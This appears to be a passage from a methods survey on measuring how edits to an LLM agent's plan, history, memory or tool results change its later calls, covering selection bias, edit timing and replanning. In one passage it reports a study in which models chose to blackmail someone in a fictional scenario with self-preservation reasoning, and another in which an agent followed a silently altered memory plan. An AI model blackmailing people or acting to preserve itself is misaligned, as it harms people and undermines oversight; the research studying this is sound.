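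The term "indirect effect" is ambiguous here. In Pearl's definition, the treatment stays at its reference level while the intermediate variable changes, which gives 0.55. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) sets the treatment to its new level, which gives 0.50. Adding the direct effect of 0.30 to this second value gives the total effect. Experimenters should therefore state which plan was in the context when the history changed.

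An interaction of 0.05 makes little difference, but some interactions are as large as the total effect. Suppose an agent writes to the hotel only if its plan includes that step and its history contains a confirmed booking, and the edited plan removes both. The four cells are then 1, 0, 0 and 0. One split assigns the whole effect to the plan, and the other assigns it all to the history. For steps that jointly cause a failure, Shah addresses this problem with the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could change. This gives 0.5 each for the hotel message, and 0.275 for the plan and 0.525 for the history for the metro lookup. The average divides the credit fairly, but it does not show that neither factor would have been enough alone, so the four cells belong in the results too.

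Small interactions take many samples to measure. With these probabilities and independent samples, an experimenter would need about a thousand branches in each cell to distinguish an interaction of 0.05 from zero, but only a few dozen to detect the total effect of 0.80.

Medical researchers cannot usually fill in all four cells. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, so patients on it take more aspirin, which may also affect their disease. To find the drug's natural direct effect, researchers would have to give each patient the drug with the amount of aspirin that the same patient takes without it. This requires testing the same people under both conditions, which is rarely possible. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) likewise notes that the crossed cells in general depend on outcomes that a normal trial never observes.

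With a language-model agent, the experimenter can combine the recorded history with the other plan and run the model on both. In the drug trial, a patient's general health might influence both aspirin use and recovery. A model's next call depends only on the text it reads and on chance, so if the experimenter has all of that text, no such hidden trait can link the history to the call. This is an advantage over most fields that study direct and indirect effects.

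The experimenter still needs many histories from each plan, because a single history shows only how much the plan matters in that situation. Pearl calls this a *controlled* direct effect. Subtracting it from the total effect does not give the effect of the history. Suppose the one frozen history includes a notice that the metro is on strike. The agent never looks up the metro under either heading, so the controlled direct effect is zero, and the subtraction would attribute the whole 0.80 to the history instead of 0.50 or 0.55. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, advise against this subtraction because the controlled effect can depend on the value at which the researcher holds the intermediate variable, even if the treatment never changes that variable.

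### Observations and the agent's own text

The history's share of 0.50 or 0.55 can include the plan's influence as well as that of the observations. Under the edited plan, the history contains the confirmation of the £210 flight, but it may also contain the agent's thought "time matters most here, so I'll take the earliest one". If that thought led the agent to choose the taxi, the agent was still following the plan, which it had restated in its own words. The replay experiment by Mehta and Datta has this limitation, because the version without the plan still contained responses that the agent had written when it could see the plan.

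An experimenter can separate the plan's influence from that of observations by changing the agent's text while holding the observations fixed, or by changing what the tools return while leaving the text alone. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, uses the first design. The tool results stay fixed, and the agent answers with its visible reasoning, an edited version of it, or no reasoning at all. The study measures whether the evidence supports the final answer. This estimates the reasoning's direct effect but leaves out any effect on which evidence the agent would have gathered, which may be the larger part in many agents.

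In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's own text affects its answers when there are no tools. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they also chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with progressively more sentences.

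This is the upper right cell of the table, which combines the original prompt with a history produced under the changed prompt. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted text grew longer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. An edited plan could presumably influence an agent's thoughts in the same gradual way. If so, some of its influence could remain in the history even after the experimenter removed the plan and every sentence that mentions it.

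A model may also write the removed text again. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues deleted sentences from the reasoning of models that went on to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario, and counted how many deletions it took before the content stopped returning. Sentences that set out a plan tended to come back, and keeping them out changed the models' decisions more than keeping out statements about self-preservation. Measuring only the first deletion would have understated the effect of the plans.

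The grid-world study by Okcu and colleagues put a model's reasoning in conflict with its current observation. At each move, the model sees the whole grid and whether it holds the key, but none of its earlier positions or moves. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision, added the first part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and made the model choose immediately. Over 396 such pairs, the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they transplanted, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

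This is a direct effect of the reasoning text on the next move, with the observation held fixed. It is large, but the forced choice may exaggerate it, since the model had no chance to compare the borrowed reasoning with the grid. It is also hard to explain why the first tenth of a borrowed trace gave its move a probability of about 0.6 or more, when in ordinary runs the eventual move averaged only 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning. The two samples of decisions may differ.

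Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about the grid while it reasoned. Its preferred move changed 682 times in the decisions they checked, but only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any of its six answers about the current state was correct. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. So even when an agent reports an observation correctly, that observation may not have determined its next call.

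A text's apparent source can matter as much as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest presenting the same words to the model as its own thought in one branch and as a tool result or user message in another. They cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues on mathematics and logic problems, in which models openly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or a memory entry than when it appeared in their own thoughts. If this holds for plans, the thought "time matters most" could keep an agent on its old course when the same words in a tool result would not.

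Earlier actions also influence later calls through the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite the ChainSWE benchmark, in which coding agents repair a series of bugs in one project. The agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when each repair started from a correct version of the project, and 36.5 percent when they built on their own earlier work.

A complete design would vary the plan, the agent's text and the observations separately, which takes eight cells. Several would make no sense, such as one where the agent books the £140 flight and the result confirms the £210 one. A more practical design keeps the calls and their results together and varies only the thoughts.

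### Step numbers after the branches diverge

The *edit distance* between two sequences of calls is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. It suits live branches better than a step-by-step comparison, because an extra call in one branch shifts all its later calls out of alignment. Suppose the original branch makes two calls, "book, message", and the edited one makes three, "check baggage, book, message". Compared step by step, no calls match, but the edit distance is only 1. Divided by the length of the longer sequence, it is 0.33.

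*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) used this measure to test how quickly coding agents diverge when a different model takes over partway through a run. The switch was between a smaller and a larger Qwen3 model and came after 30 or 70 percent of the original run. In control branches, the same model continued. After early switches, the next command differed from the recorded one in 74 to 77 percent of branches, compared with 35 percent of controls for the smaller model and 6 percent for the larger. Only 3 to 8 percent of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference.

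When the larger model handed over early to the smaller one, the average edit distance was 0.90, against 0.23 for the controls. When the smaller model handed over early to the larger one, it was 0.94, but the controls averaged 0.67 even at temperature 0. Gonuguntla attributes the controls' high distance to how the server ran the smaller model. Without the controls, an experimenter would have mistaken this variation for an effect of the switch.

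Changing the model is a bigger intervention than changing the plan, so branches under two plans may diverge more slowly. Still, the result shows why a frozen history cannot replace a live continuation. If the experimenter shows the edited plan with the original run's history at step 20, the agent may be in a situation it would never have reached under that plan. Gonuguntla also tried to predict the outcome of each switch from the second model's own recorded run. In all five cases where the predicted or actual outcome was a success, the prediction was wrong. There were so few of these cases because the small models solved almost none of the tasks.

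One remedy is to compare matching events instead of step numbers, such as the first transport lookup after a confirmed booking. Another is to measure the edit distance between whole sequences and subtract the distance between unedited reruns. Both give the total effect of editing the plan. Once the histories differ, no method of aligning the branches can isolate the direct effect.

### Keeping only the runs that stayed on track

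Leaving out branches that never reach the chosen event can hide an edit's effect. Suppose an agent runs 100 tasks under each plan. Under the original plan, it always books a flight and writes to the hotel. Under the edited plan, which requires arrival before noon, it finds no suitable flight in 40 tasks and gives up. In the other 60, it books a flight and writes to the hotel. The message rate across all branches therefore falls from 100 to 60 percent. Among only the branches with a booking, the rate is 100 percent under both plans, so the edit appears to have no effect.

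Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured a related bias in tests of whether models respond properly to a changed step. Let $A$ be 1 if the model gives the right new answer after the change and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 if it solved the unchanged task. Some studies score only the cases with $C = 1$. The score then differs from the score over all cases by

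$$\Delta = P(A = 1 \mid C = 1) - P(A = 1) = \frac{P(A = 1, C = 1) - P(A = 1)\,P(C = 1)}{P(C = 1)},$$

and the numerator of the last fraction is the covariance of $A$ and $C$.

The gap is zero only if solving the original task is uncorrelated with responding properly to the change, which is always the case when the model solves every task.

Pan and Pan tested this on arithmetic problems in which a program could change one intermediate value and compute the new answer. GLM-5.3 solved 51.5 percent of 1,000 unchanged problems. It responded properly to the change in 50.7 percent of all the problems and 58.1 percent of those it had solved, a gap of 7.4 points with an interval from 4.3 to 10.4. The gap was also positive for the three other models that made mistakes, though two of the intervals include zero. Each model answered the changed problem from scratch in a new prompt, so its response rate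 reflects the total effect of the changed value on the answer. Counting only the problems GLM-5.3 had solved overestimates its rate by 7.4 points.

Part of the gap arises because easier problems are more likely both to be solved and to get a proper response. Differences in the number of operations account for a little over two fifths of the gap, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. Looking only at correct answers could also create a correlation that does not exist across all cases. A model can get the right answer by following its reasoning or by using a shortcut. Correct answers that did not come from the reasoning must mostly have come from a shortcut, so the two appear linked among correct answers even if they are independent overall. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in their main runs, so this explanation remains theoretical for those runs.

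A plan edit adds a further difficulty, because it can change which runs succeed. If $F$ and $F'$ are the true rates of a later call under the two plans, and $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ are the gaps that selection introduces, the experimenter who keeps only successful runs measures

$$(F + \Delta) - (F' + \Delta') = (F - F') + (\Delta - \Delta').$$

The bias cancels only if both gaps are the same size, and there is little reason to expect equal gaps when one plan makes the harder tasks fail.

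Comparing only branches with the same observation causes a similar problem. Didelez and colleagues explain that a variable measured between two treatments can carry part of the first treatment's effect and also distort estimates of the second's. The booking confirmation is such a variable. If the experimenter keeps only the branches that booked the £140 flight, the comparison leaves out part of the plan's effect. The remaining "Save time" branches are also unusual, because something made the agent choose the slower flight despite the plan, perhaps a thought about the user's budget that would also make it prefer the metro.

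The experimenter can remove the bias by scoring every branch and counting a missing call as one the agent did not make. The result then includes the edit's effect on whether the agent gets that far, which is usually what a user cares about. To study the later choice on its own, the experimenter can take all the original runs that reached it, freeze their histories just before the call, and show the agent each history under both plans. Both plans are tested on the same histories, so the selection is the same for both. The result is the edit's direct effect on the choice, and it applies only to situations that the original plan leads to.

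### Histories that contradict the plan

An experimenter might pair an edited plan that begins "Ask the user before you book anything" with a history in which the agent has already booked a flight without asking. The model may then apologise, cancel the flight or ask the user what to do. The contradiction between plan and history causes these responses, and an agent that had this plan from the start would seldom face it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such combinations "off-support". Their example is a history from which the experimenter has removed an error while the environment still contains the damage. For instance, an agent might read in its history that it booked the right flight, then find the wrong one in the booking system.

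Macar and colleagues provide evidence that such mismatches distort the measured effect. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail into the models' reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or a different run of the same model, barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same kind of meaning that the model itself had produced at the insertion point had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped blackmail altogether. The model's own sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding reasoning 11 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 28 percent for the others.

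The grid-world result suggests the opposite, since borrowed reasoning about a different position easily outweighed the grid in the prompt. The tests differed in many respects, but the most important is probably that Macar and colleagues let the models continue reasoning, while Okcu and colleagues forced an immediate move. Models that continued reasoning could ignore or overrule a sentence that did not fit. A contradictory history can thus make the text's influence look smaller or larger than it is, and an experimenter cannot correct for this error by assuming its direction.

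It helps to choose edits that leave both histories believable under both plans. Editing a priority is better than editing a requirement, since an agent told to keep costs down might still book the £210 flight if it arrives in time for a meeting. The experimenter can check whether the histories are believable by running each plan many times and counting how often the calls in one plan's histories also occur under the other. A dated note, such as "the user changed the priority after the booking", can also explain a mismatch between plan and history, provided the matched cells contain a similar note. The experimenter can instead keep the calls and results and let the model rewrite its thoughts under the new plan. Any influence that passes through the thoughts then counts towards the plan's effect, so the result is not comparable with that of a design that keeps the original thoughts.

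These methods do not help when the two plans lead to incompatible situations. An agent whose plan requires approval before booking will not reach step five with an unapproved flight, so the edit's direct effect at that step describes a case that never arises. The experimenter can still report the edit's total effect, or measure its direct effect just before the booking, when the history fits both plans.

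## How the timing of an edit changes its effect

If the experimenter changes "cheapest" to "earliest" right after the flight search, the travel agent can still book either flight. After the £140 booking, the same edit has an effect only if the agent cancels the booking, and after the message to the hotel it will probably change nothing. Later edits have less effect partly because fewer steps remain, but the agent has also read more by then, and the old plan may remain in its thoughts, its memory or a half-completed web form.

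Timing can mean how far into the run the edit comes, or how many calls pass before the experimenter looks for its effect. Few experiments vary both, and even fewer edit a plan, so some of the evidence comes from tests that changed a user's request, a note or a memory entry instead.

### How many steps are left

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted web agents with a new message from the user. They first ran each agent on 165 tasks with a request that lacked a detail, contained a mistake or had unnecessary conditions. They then replayed each run to 60 percent of its length, inserted a message that put the request right, and let the agent continue. For each number of actions $k$ after the message, they report the share of the $N$ tasks that the agent had completed,

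$$\mathrm{SR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\tau_i \leq k],$$

where $\tau_i$ is the number of actions the agent needed on task $i$.

This curve gives a rough idea of how running short of steps affects an agent. When the message added a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50 percent of the tasks after ten further actions and 55 percent after thirty. The figures were 40 and 44 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 33 and 38 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Cutting the remaining steps from thirty to ten would therefore have lowered these 2025 models' completion rates by only four or five points, though a much smaller allowance would have lowered them sharply. The estimate doesn't include any other effects of editing late, because all the messages arrived at the same relative point.

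In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported the difference for the wrong route. If the user had sent the change before the agent filled in the form, the agent would have had no old entry to correct.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested interventions that rolled an agent back or appended a message to its context. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at steps 0 and 1, in runs that would otherwise have succeeded immediately. A single rollback often led the agent to abandon a correct answer and start searching unnecessarily.

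This doesn't necessarily mean that agents are easiest to disrupt at the start. A run that would succeed at step 1 ends before it can be edited at step 5, and the runs that do reach step 5 tend to be on harder tasks, where agents succeed less often even without an edit, so an edit can lower the success rate less. A fair comparison would require editing the same runs at several points, using only runs long enough to reach the latest one, and rerunning them unedited from each point. Giving every branch the same number of remaining steps would remove the effect of the step budget.

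### What the agent has already concluded

Late in a task, an agent may have settled on a course that no longer depends on the wording of its plan. Okcu and colleagues found a similar effect within single decisions in their grid world. The later a sentence was inserted into the agent's reasoning, the less it swayed the next move, with a rank correlation of −0.436 (−1 would be an unbroken decline). The model also resisted more when it was more certain of its move, but this correlation shrank from −0.421 to −0.175 once they allowed for the sentence's position. Position and certainty are so closely related that it is hard to tell which one made the model resist.

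Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied outdated conclusions over several tool calls. Their agent has to archive the unlocked files in a small file system. Occasionally, a background job switches a file between locked and unlocked, and a message names the file but not its new state. A note such as "beta.log is unlocked" can therefore be correct when the agent writes it and wrong a step later. The note is comparable to a thought that an agent wrote under its old plan, and the message is comparable to the edit.

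The experimenters took saved histories in which the agent's latest note about a file was correct, then asked for the next command with and without a new announcement about that file. In 75 of these histories, the note called the file unlocked and the announcement meant that it was now locked. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning first, it moved the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases, even though the newer announcement was in the same context as the old note. It did so in 10 cases when the experimenters had removed its earlier notes.

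Letting the model reason before issuing the command reduced the mistakes from 31 to 21. In all 21, the same file's lock had also switched earlier in the history, so the model may have confused the two announcements. In a new comparison, Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each announcement with its position in the run. This reduced the mistakes from 26 to 13 when the model reasoned first, but did not clearly help when it acted without reasoning. An experimenter who edits a plan late could number the versions so that the model can tell which is newer.

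Correcting individual statements in old text may not be enough. Mouseli and Moayedi also changed only the statements about the lock in completed reasoning, and the next command changed in just one pair of histories. When they replaced the entire reasoning with reasoning written for an unlocked file, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, which it never did with its own reasoning. The model's next command seems to depend more on the conclusion of the reasoning than on the facts stated before it. So the travel agent's thought "I'll take the 14:15" could matter more than an old "cheapest" a few lines above it, and a long history will contain many such conclusions.

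Old reasoning also had more influence in longer runs. For Qwen3-8B agents that reasoned before every command, keeping all the earlier reasoning made almost no difference over eight turns, but it cut rule violations from 4.6 to 1.7 percent over sixteen turns. After a plan edit, old reasoning could just as easily hinder the agent, although the evidence is limited to two small models in a file system with four files.

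### Altering the plan in an agent's memory

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a timed plan edit in *Don't Lose the Thread*. Their system, CORAL, gives a web-search agent a memory that holds the facts it has confirmed and its plan, with completed subgoals marked. When the conversation gets too long, the agent can clear it and continue with only the system prompt, the question and the memory.

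Zhu and colleagues tested the effects of errors in the memory by manually altering entries in otherwise successful runs on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants.

| Altered entry | Time of the alteration | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Right after the agent recorded it | Adopted the altered plan without objection and carried it out to the end |
| Fact | Several steps after the agent recorded it, with the source still in the conversation | Often noticed the inconsistency |
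| Fact | After a reset had removed the source | Never recovered |

They describe the study as qualitative and give no counts. "Often" could mean three runs out of four or thirty out of forty.

Their explanation is that an agent can catch an error only while something in its context contradicts it. This is plausible, but the edits differed in what they altered as well as when. A web page can show that a fact is wrong, but a plan is a choice, and many different plans would work. To isolate the effect of timing, one would also have to alter a plan late in the run and a fact just after the agent recorded it. A fact altered that soon might be the easiest error to catch, because the agent would have just read the page that supports the true one.

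An example run from Zhu and colleagues casts doubt on their claim that the agent had nothing to check the early plan against. The agent writes the plan into the call that stores it, and that call stays in the conversation until the next reset. Unless the experimenters also altered the call, the agent still had its original plan in context and followed the altered copy anyway. The memory tool returns only "Memory updated", and the agent gets the stored entries back at the reset. An agent may therefore read an altered entry long after the experimenter changed it, so an experiment on timing should record both when the entry was changed and when the agent read it.

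After a reset, the agent still has its search tools and could look a fact up again if it had a reason to doubt it. Zhu and colleagues therefore also go too far when they call errors after a reset undetectable "in principle". They suggest storing a pointer to the source with each fact, which would make checking easier.

Resets are also more common in runs that fail. After full training, the agent cleared its conversation 0.12 times per successful run on average and 0.28 times per failed one. Anyone comparing edits before and after a reset would have to account for this, or they could mistake the effect of task difficulty for an effect of timing.

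A memory can also be falsified along with the history behind it. The software in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) rewrites both the stored entry and the step that produced it. For example, it changes a user's preference for black running shoes to red ones in both places, so the original doesn't survive in the history. This tests how an agent acts on a consistently wrong past, but not whether it notices a change.

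*StateWise* (2026) gives the kind of numbers that the CORAL probe lacks, but for a simpler comparison in which only one memory record differs. Over 150 cases, the agent's main outcome score was 80.7 percent with the correct record and 45.3 percent without it. The score with a corrupted record was only modestly lower than with no record. Deleting a bad record did little good because the agent still lacked the correct information.

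People also edit plans between steps when they debug agents. In the eight sessions of *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), participants edited agents' messages 24 times and ran the agents again. The most common edits made an instruction more specific, while others simplified it or changed the plan's goal. Participants chose when to edit and what to write while trying to fix a particular problem, so the sessions can't separate the effect of timing from that of content.

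### The same run with and without its plan

Mehta and Datta's replays, with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, also show how the plan's effect on the model changes with the number of steps since then. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Don't Persist*, the first version of *Plans Fade Fast*, measure that effect before each action $s$ as the cosine distance between the hidden state with the plan, $\mathbf{h}^A_s$, and the one without it, $\mathbf{h}^B_s$:

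$$d_s = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{h}^A_s \cdot \mathbf{h}^B_s}{\lVert \mathbf{h}^A_s \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{h}^B_s \rVert}.$$

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Before the plan it was practically zero because the two histories were still identical. Over 80 tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the average distance fell from 0.453 at the first action to 0.110 at the second, 0.060 at the third and 0.027 at the fifth. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, it fell from 0.445 to 0.036 in one step.

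Mehta and Datta took this as evidence that the model does not carry its plan forward internally and has to reread it, but that already follows from how these agents work. When the software sends the model a history without the plan, the model computes its hidden states from that text, so the plan can survive only in something the agent wrote later. The replays do add a measure of how much the plan's presence changes the hidden state at each step.

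Even that measure reflects more than the plan's content. At the first action, the plan exchange comes last in one history and is missing from the other. By the second action, both histories end with the same call and result. An unrelated exchange, such as one about airport lounges, might therefore produce the same large distance at the first action and steep fall by the second. To control for this and for the differences in length and position, Mehta and Datta propose replacing the plan with filler of the same length or with a shuffled plan.

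In the Qwen3 runs, the distance instead grew from 0.030 at the second action to about 0.13 at the nineteenth, though over only 15 tasks. A small distance also does not rule out an effect on behaviour, because two nearly parallel hidden states can still lead to different calls. Measuring a plan's direct effect on a later call requires comparing the calls themselves.

### Plan text that the agent writes again

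If the agent's later thoughts repeat the plan, the distance between the histories with and without the plan understates the plan's effect. Mehta and Datta suspected this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which writes out its reasoning before each action. On five household tasks, the distance at the first action was only 0.022. When they also removed the earlier blocks of reasoning from the history without the plan, but left them in the history with it, the distance rose to 0.058.

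Restated text probably hides part of a plan's effect in long runs, but this result is weak evidence for it. In the paper's numbering, the first action is the agent's next turn after the plan, so any reasoning blocks still in the history at that point must have been written before the plan. They could contain similar ideas, but they couldn't be restatements of it. Removing text from only one history also makes the two differ for reasons unrelated to the plan. As a check, Mehta and Datta applied the same removal to Llama and found almost no change. But Llama doesn't write such blocks, so nothing was removed, and the check didn't test the effect of deleting unrelated reasoning. They suggest removing the blocks from both histories or replacing them with neutral text of the same length.

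The Llama figures also contain an unexplained gap. Llama's average distance at the first action was 0.099 on the same five tasks but 0.453 across the 80 tasks, and each of the six task types averaged between 0.445 and 0.474.

Restating a plan affects later edits mainly by keeping the old version recent. An agent that writes "next, the cheapest flight" before every call puts a new copy of that step near the end of its context. The periodic reminders in *From Plan to Action* were designed to have a similar effect. If someone later edits the original plan at the top of the context, the agent may still follow the more recent copy.

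### Removing the plan with the rest of the history

Long-running agents often drop or summarise old text to stay within the model's context limit, and a plan written at the start may be among the first text affected. Mehta and Datta tested this with Llama-3.1-70B on 30 household tasks, with five runs per task and at most 20 steps per run. Under one policy, a detector trained on the model's hidden states triggered the software to reinsert the plan, about six times per run.

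| What the agent could read | Successful runs out of 150 | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7 |
| System prompt and last four messages | 33 | 22.0 |
| The same, with the plan always kept | 31 | 20.7 |
| The same, with the plan reinserted when the detector called for it | 37 | 24.7 |

The loss of 34.7 points is large, but eviction removed nearly all the old calls and observations along with the plan. Keeping the plan recovered none of the loss. A plan that begins "find the mug" gives little help to an agent that no longer has a record of which cupboards it has searched.

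None of the four policies removes the plan but keeps the rest of the agent's history. The results therefore show only that the plan did not help an agent that had lost almost everything else. The plan might matter a great deal to an agent that can also see how far it has got, or it might make no difference.

The first version, *Plans Don't Persist* (2026), released in June, made a stronger claim. Its abstract attributes the 34.7-point loss to "naive plan eviction". The body says that agents keep no usable plan once the text is gone, as expected from the falling distances, and that plans are unsafe to drop. But it also suggests that the plan failed to help because the eviction had removed the recent actions and observations that the agent needed. The revised version, *Plans Fade Fast*, no longer attributes the loss to the removal of the plan. Its title is also more cautious, because the replays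 measured a distance that fell quickly in Llama, and "don't persist" was an interpretation of that result.

A smaller experiment in the first version tested whether bringing the agent back to its plan during a run helps. On 30 other household tasks, some agents received no intervention, some received one when the detector triggered it, and others replanned every time. The number of tasks completed differed by at most one across the three groups. With so few tasks, the experiment could have detected only a large benefit. An agent that is already following its plan also has little reason to change course when it reads the same plan again.

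## Replanning and recovery after an edit

An agent that revises its plan can undo an edit before any tool call reflects it. Suppose that, after the flight search, the experimenter shortens step three of the travel plan from "Book the cheapest flight that lands before 6 p.m." to "Book the cheapest flight". The cheapest flight costs £95 and lands at 19:25, so an agent that follows the edited step misses the user's deadline. If the agent instead books the £140 flight, as it would have without the edit, it may have ignored the plan, or it may have compared the plan with the user's request, restored the deadline, and followed the repaired plan.

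A replanner has little reason to reverse an edit that changes "cheapest" to "earliest". Deleting the deadline makes the plan worse, so a good replanner has reason to restore it.

### The same edit under three kinds of replanning

In an agent that replans after every step, such as Plan-and-Act, the effect of an edit depends on whether it is made just before the planner runs or just before the executor runs. If the planner runs first, it can write the deadline back into step three before the executor reads the plan, in which case the experimenter sees no change in what the agent does. If the executor runs first, it may book the £95 flight. The planner then reads a confirmation with a 19:25 arrival and can add steps to cancel that booking and make another.

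An agent that replans only on failure will probably leave the edit in place. In their database tasks, Otani and colleagues count a call as failed if it returns no valid result, and by that standard the late booking is a success. The agent tells the hotel 19:25 and finishes. If the £95 flight has sold out, the booking fails and the replanner writes a new plan from the request and the history. That plan will probably include the deadline, which would undo the edit.

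Without replanning, a program that dispatches the plan's steps books the £95 flight. A model that treats the plan as advisory may still notice the deadline in the request and book the £140 flight. This agent has no replanner, but one thought before the booking can have the same effect.

Tools can repair edits too. When a planner in the study by Otani and colleagues queried a database for a field that did not exist, the software looked for similar field names and had a language model check the match. An edit that changed "employee_counts" to "employees" might have had no effect because the tool accepted both names. Otani and colleagues switched this matching off for some runs, and an experimenter who edits arguments should do the same.

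### Coding what the agent did

A record of changed and unchanged calls does not separate these cases. Five codes cover most of them:

| Code | What the record shows | Example with the deadline deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the edit | The agent carries out the edited step and leaves the result in place | It books the £95 flight and tells the hotel 19:25 |
| Departs without comment | The agent acts against the edited step, and no thought, message or new plan explains why | It books the £140 flight |
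| Revises openly | The agent names the problem or rewrites the plan before it acts | It writes that 19:25 is too late, then books the £140 flight |
| Follows, then repairs | The agent carries out the edited step and later reverses it or makes up for it | It books the £95 flight, cancels it and books the £140 one |
| Fails | The agent settles on neither course | It makes invalid calls or runs out of steps |

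Task success belongs in its own column because a model that follows this edit fails the task, whereas one that follows "earliest" does not. The second code describes only what appears in the record, since a model can notice a conflict without writing about it.

Coders should read the calls, thoughts and plan versions before they learn how the run ended, because a good ending makes an accidental departure from the plan look deliberate. Two people should code a sample independently, because the judges in the study by Oota and colleagues often disagreed about whether an agent had kept to its plan, and these codes require finer judgments.

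### Which version of the plan to score

If the planner restores the deadline and the executor then books the £140 flight, the executor has followed its instructions. Scoring that booking against the edited plan would wrongly count it as a violation, so the experimenter should score each call against the plan that was active when the executor made it.

This rule alone would not show whether the edit survived, since an agent whose planner immediately reversed every edit could still have perfect adherence. The experimenter also has to keep a fixed copy of the edited plan and record, before each call, whether the active plan still contains the change. Planners rarely copy a plan word for word, so this check should compare content rather than wording. For the travel plan, the check is whether step three still permits a landing after six.

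Let $K = 1$ if the edit is still in the active plan when the agent books, and $E = 1$ if the agent makes the booking that the edit calls for. Then

$$P(E{=}1) = P(K{=}1)\,P(E{=}1 \mid K{=}1) + P(K{=}0)\,P(E{=}1 \mid K{=}0).$$

Suppose the edit survives in 40 percent of branches. The agent books the £95 flight in 90 percent of those and in 5 percent of the rest. The overall rate is

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.39.$$

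The executor nearly always follows the active plan, but the planner drops most of the edits. An experimenter who looked only at bookings might therefore wrongly conclude that the executor often ignores its plan. For a user who wants corrections to take effect, the relevant figure is 39 percent.

Selection may bias the 90 percent figure as an estimate of how the executor would treat every edit. The planner may leave an edit alone mainly when the conflict is hard to spot, and the executor is then likely to miss it too. Keeping only the runs that stayed on track introduces the same kind of bias.

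### Switching off the replanner

To avoid that selection, the experimenter can add branches in which the replanner never runs and the executor receives the edited plan unchanged at every step. These show how the executor responds when nothing else can repair the plan. The experimenter also needs to run the original plan with the replanner off, because a planner like the one in Plan-and-Act also passes on new information, and the executor may do worse without that information whichever plan it follows.

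A milder version leaves the replanner on, but the software restores the edited step after each revision, so the executor still gets the planner's other updates. However, the planner may write later steps for a flight that step three no longer selects.

Otani and colleagues point out that many comparisons between planning ahead and planning step by step did not let the agents that planned ahead replan, which made them look brittle. When they allowed replanning after failures, they found no statistical evidence that planning step by step was more accurate, and planning ahead used a third to a half as many tokens. An experimenter who tests an agent without its replanner could likewise blame the plan for failures that the full agent would have recovered from.

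### Withholding the evidence

Another pair of branches can show what prompts a repair. The agent that booked the £95 flight may cancel it because the confirmation shows a time of 19:25. The experimenter can shorten the confirmation to a booking reference, without adding anything false, and see whether the agent still cancels. If it cancels less often, the removed details were prompting some of the repairs, but if the rate stays the same, the search results and the request were probably enough to prompt them.

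All these branches should start from the same saved state, just after the agent has requested the £95 flight and before the confirmation arrives. The shortened confirmation should also be tested with the original plan, since a missing arrival time might lead an agent to make an extra lookup even if its plan hasn't been edited.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that with the replanner on, the repair rate is 60 percent with the full confirmation and 20 percent with the short one, which omits the arrival time. With the replanner off, the rates are 25 and 15 percent. Omitting the arrival time lowers the repair rate by 40 points when the replanner is on but only 10 when it is off. The confirmation therefore affects repairs mostly through the replanner, and the executor makes little use of it on its own.

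### Recovery from faulty tools

Most experiments on recovery change what a tool returns and leave the agent's instructions alone. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a set of 400 simulated tasks that chain together tools for travel, finance, shopping and similar work. They drew a graph of each task's calls and listed the valid paths through it. They set up each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault, making 2,000 test cases, and ran nine models with a limit of 25 steps.

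A fault either produced an error message or was *silent*, where the tool returned a well-formed result with wrong content. Each fault was also either temporary, disappearing when the agent tried again, or lasting. A run counted as recovered if the agent retried a temporary fault, worked around a lasting one, or stopped when no other path existed. The table shows the average share of runs that recovered after meeting a fault, when the prompt warned that tools might fail.

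| | Temporary fault (%) | Lasting fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Error message** | 81.4 | 38.1 |
| **Silent wrong result** | 27.7 | 17.6 |

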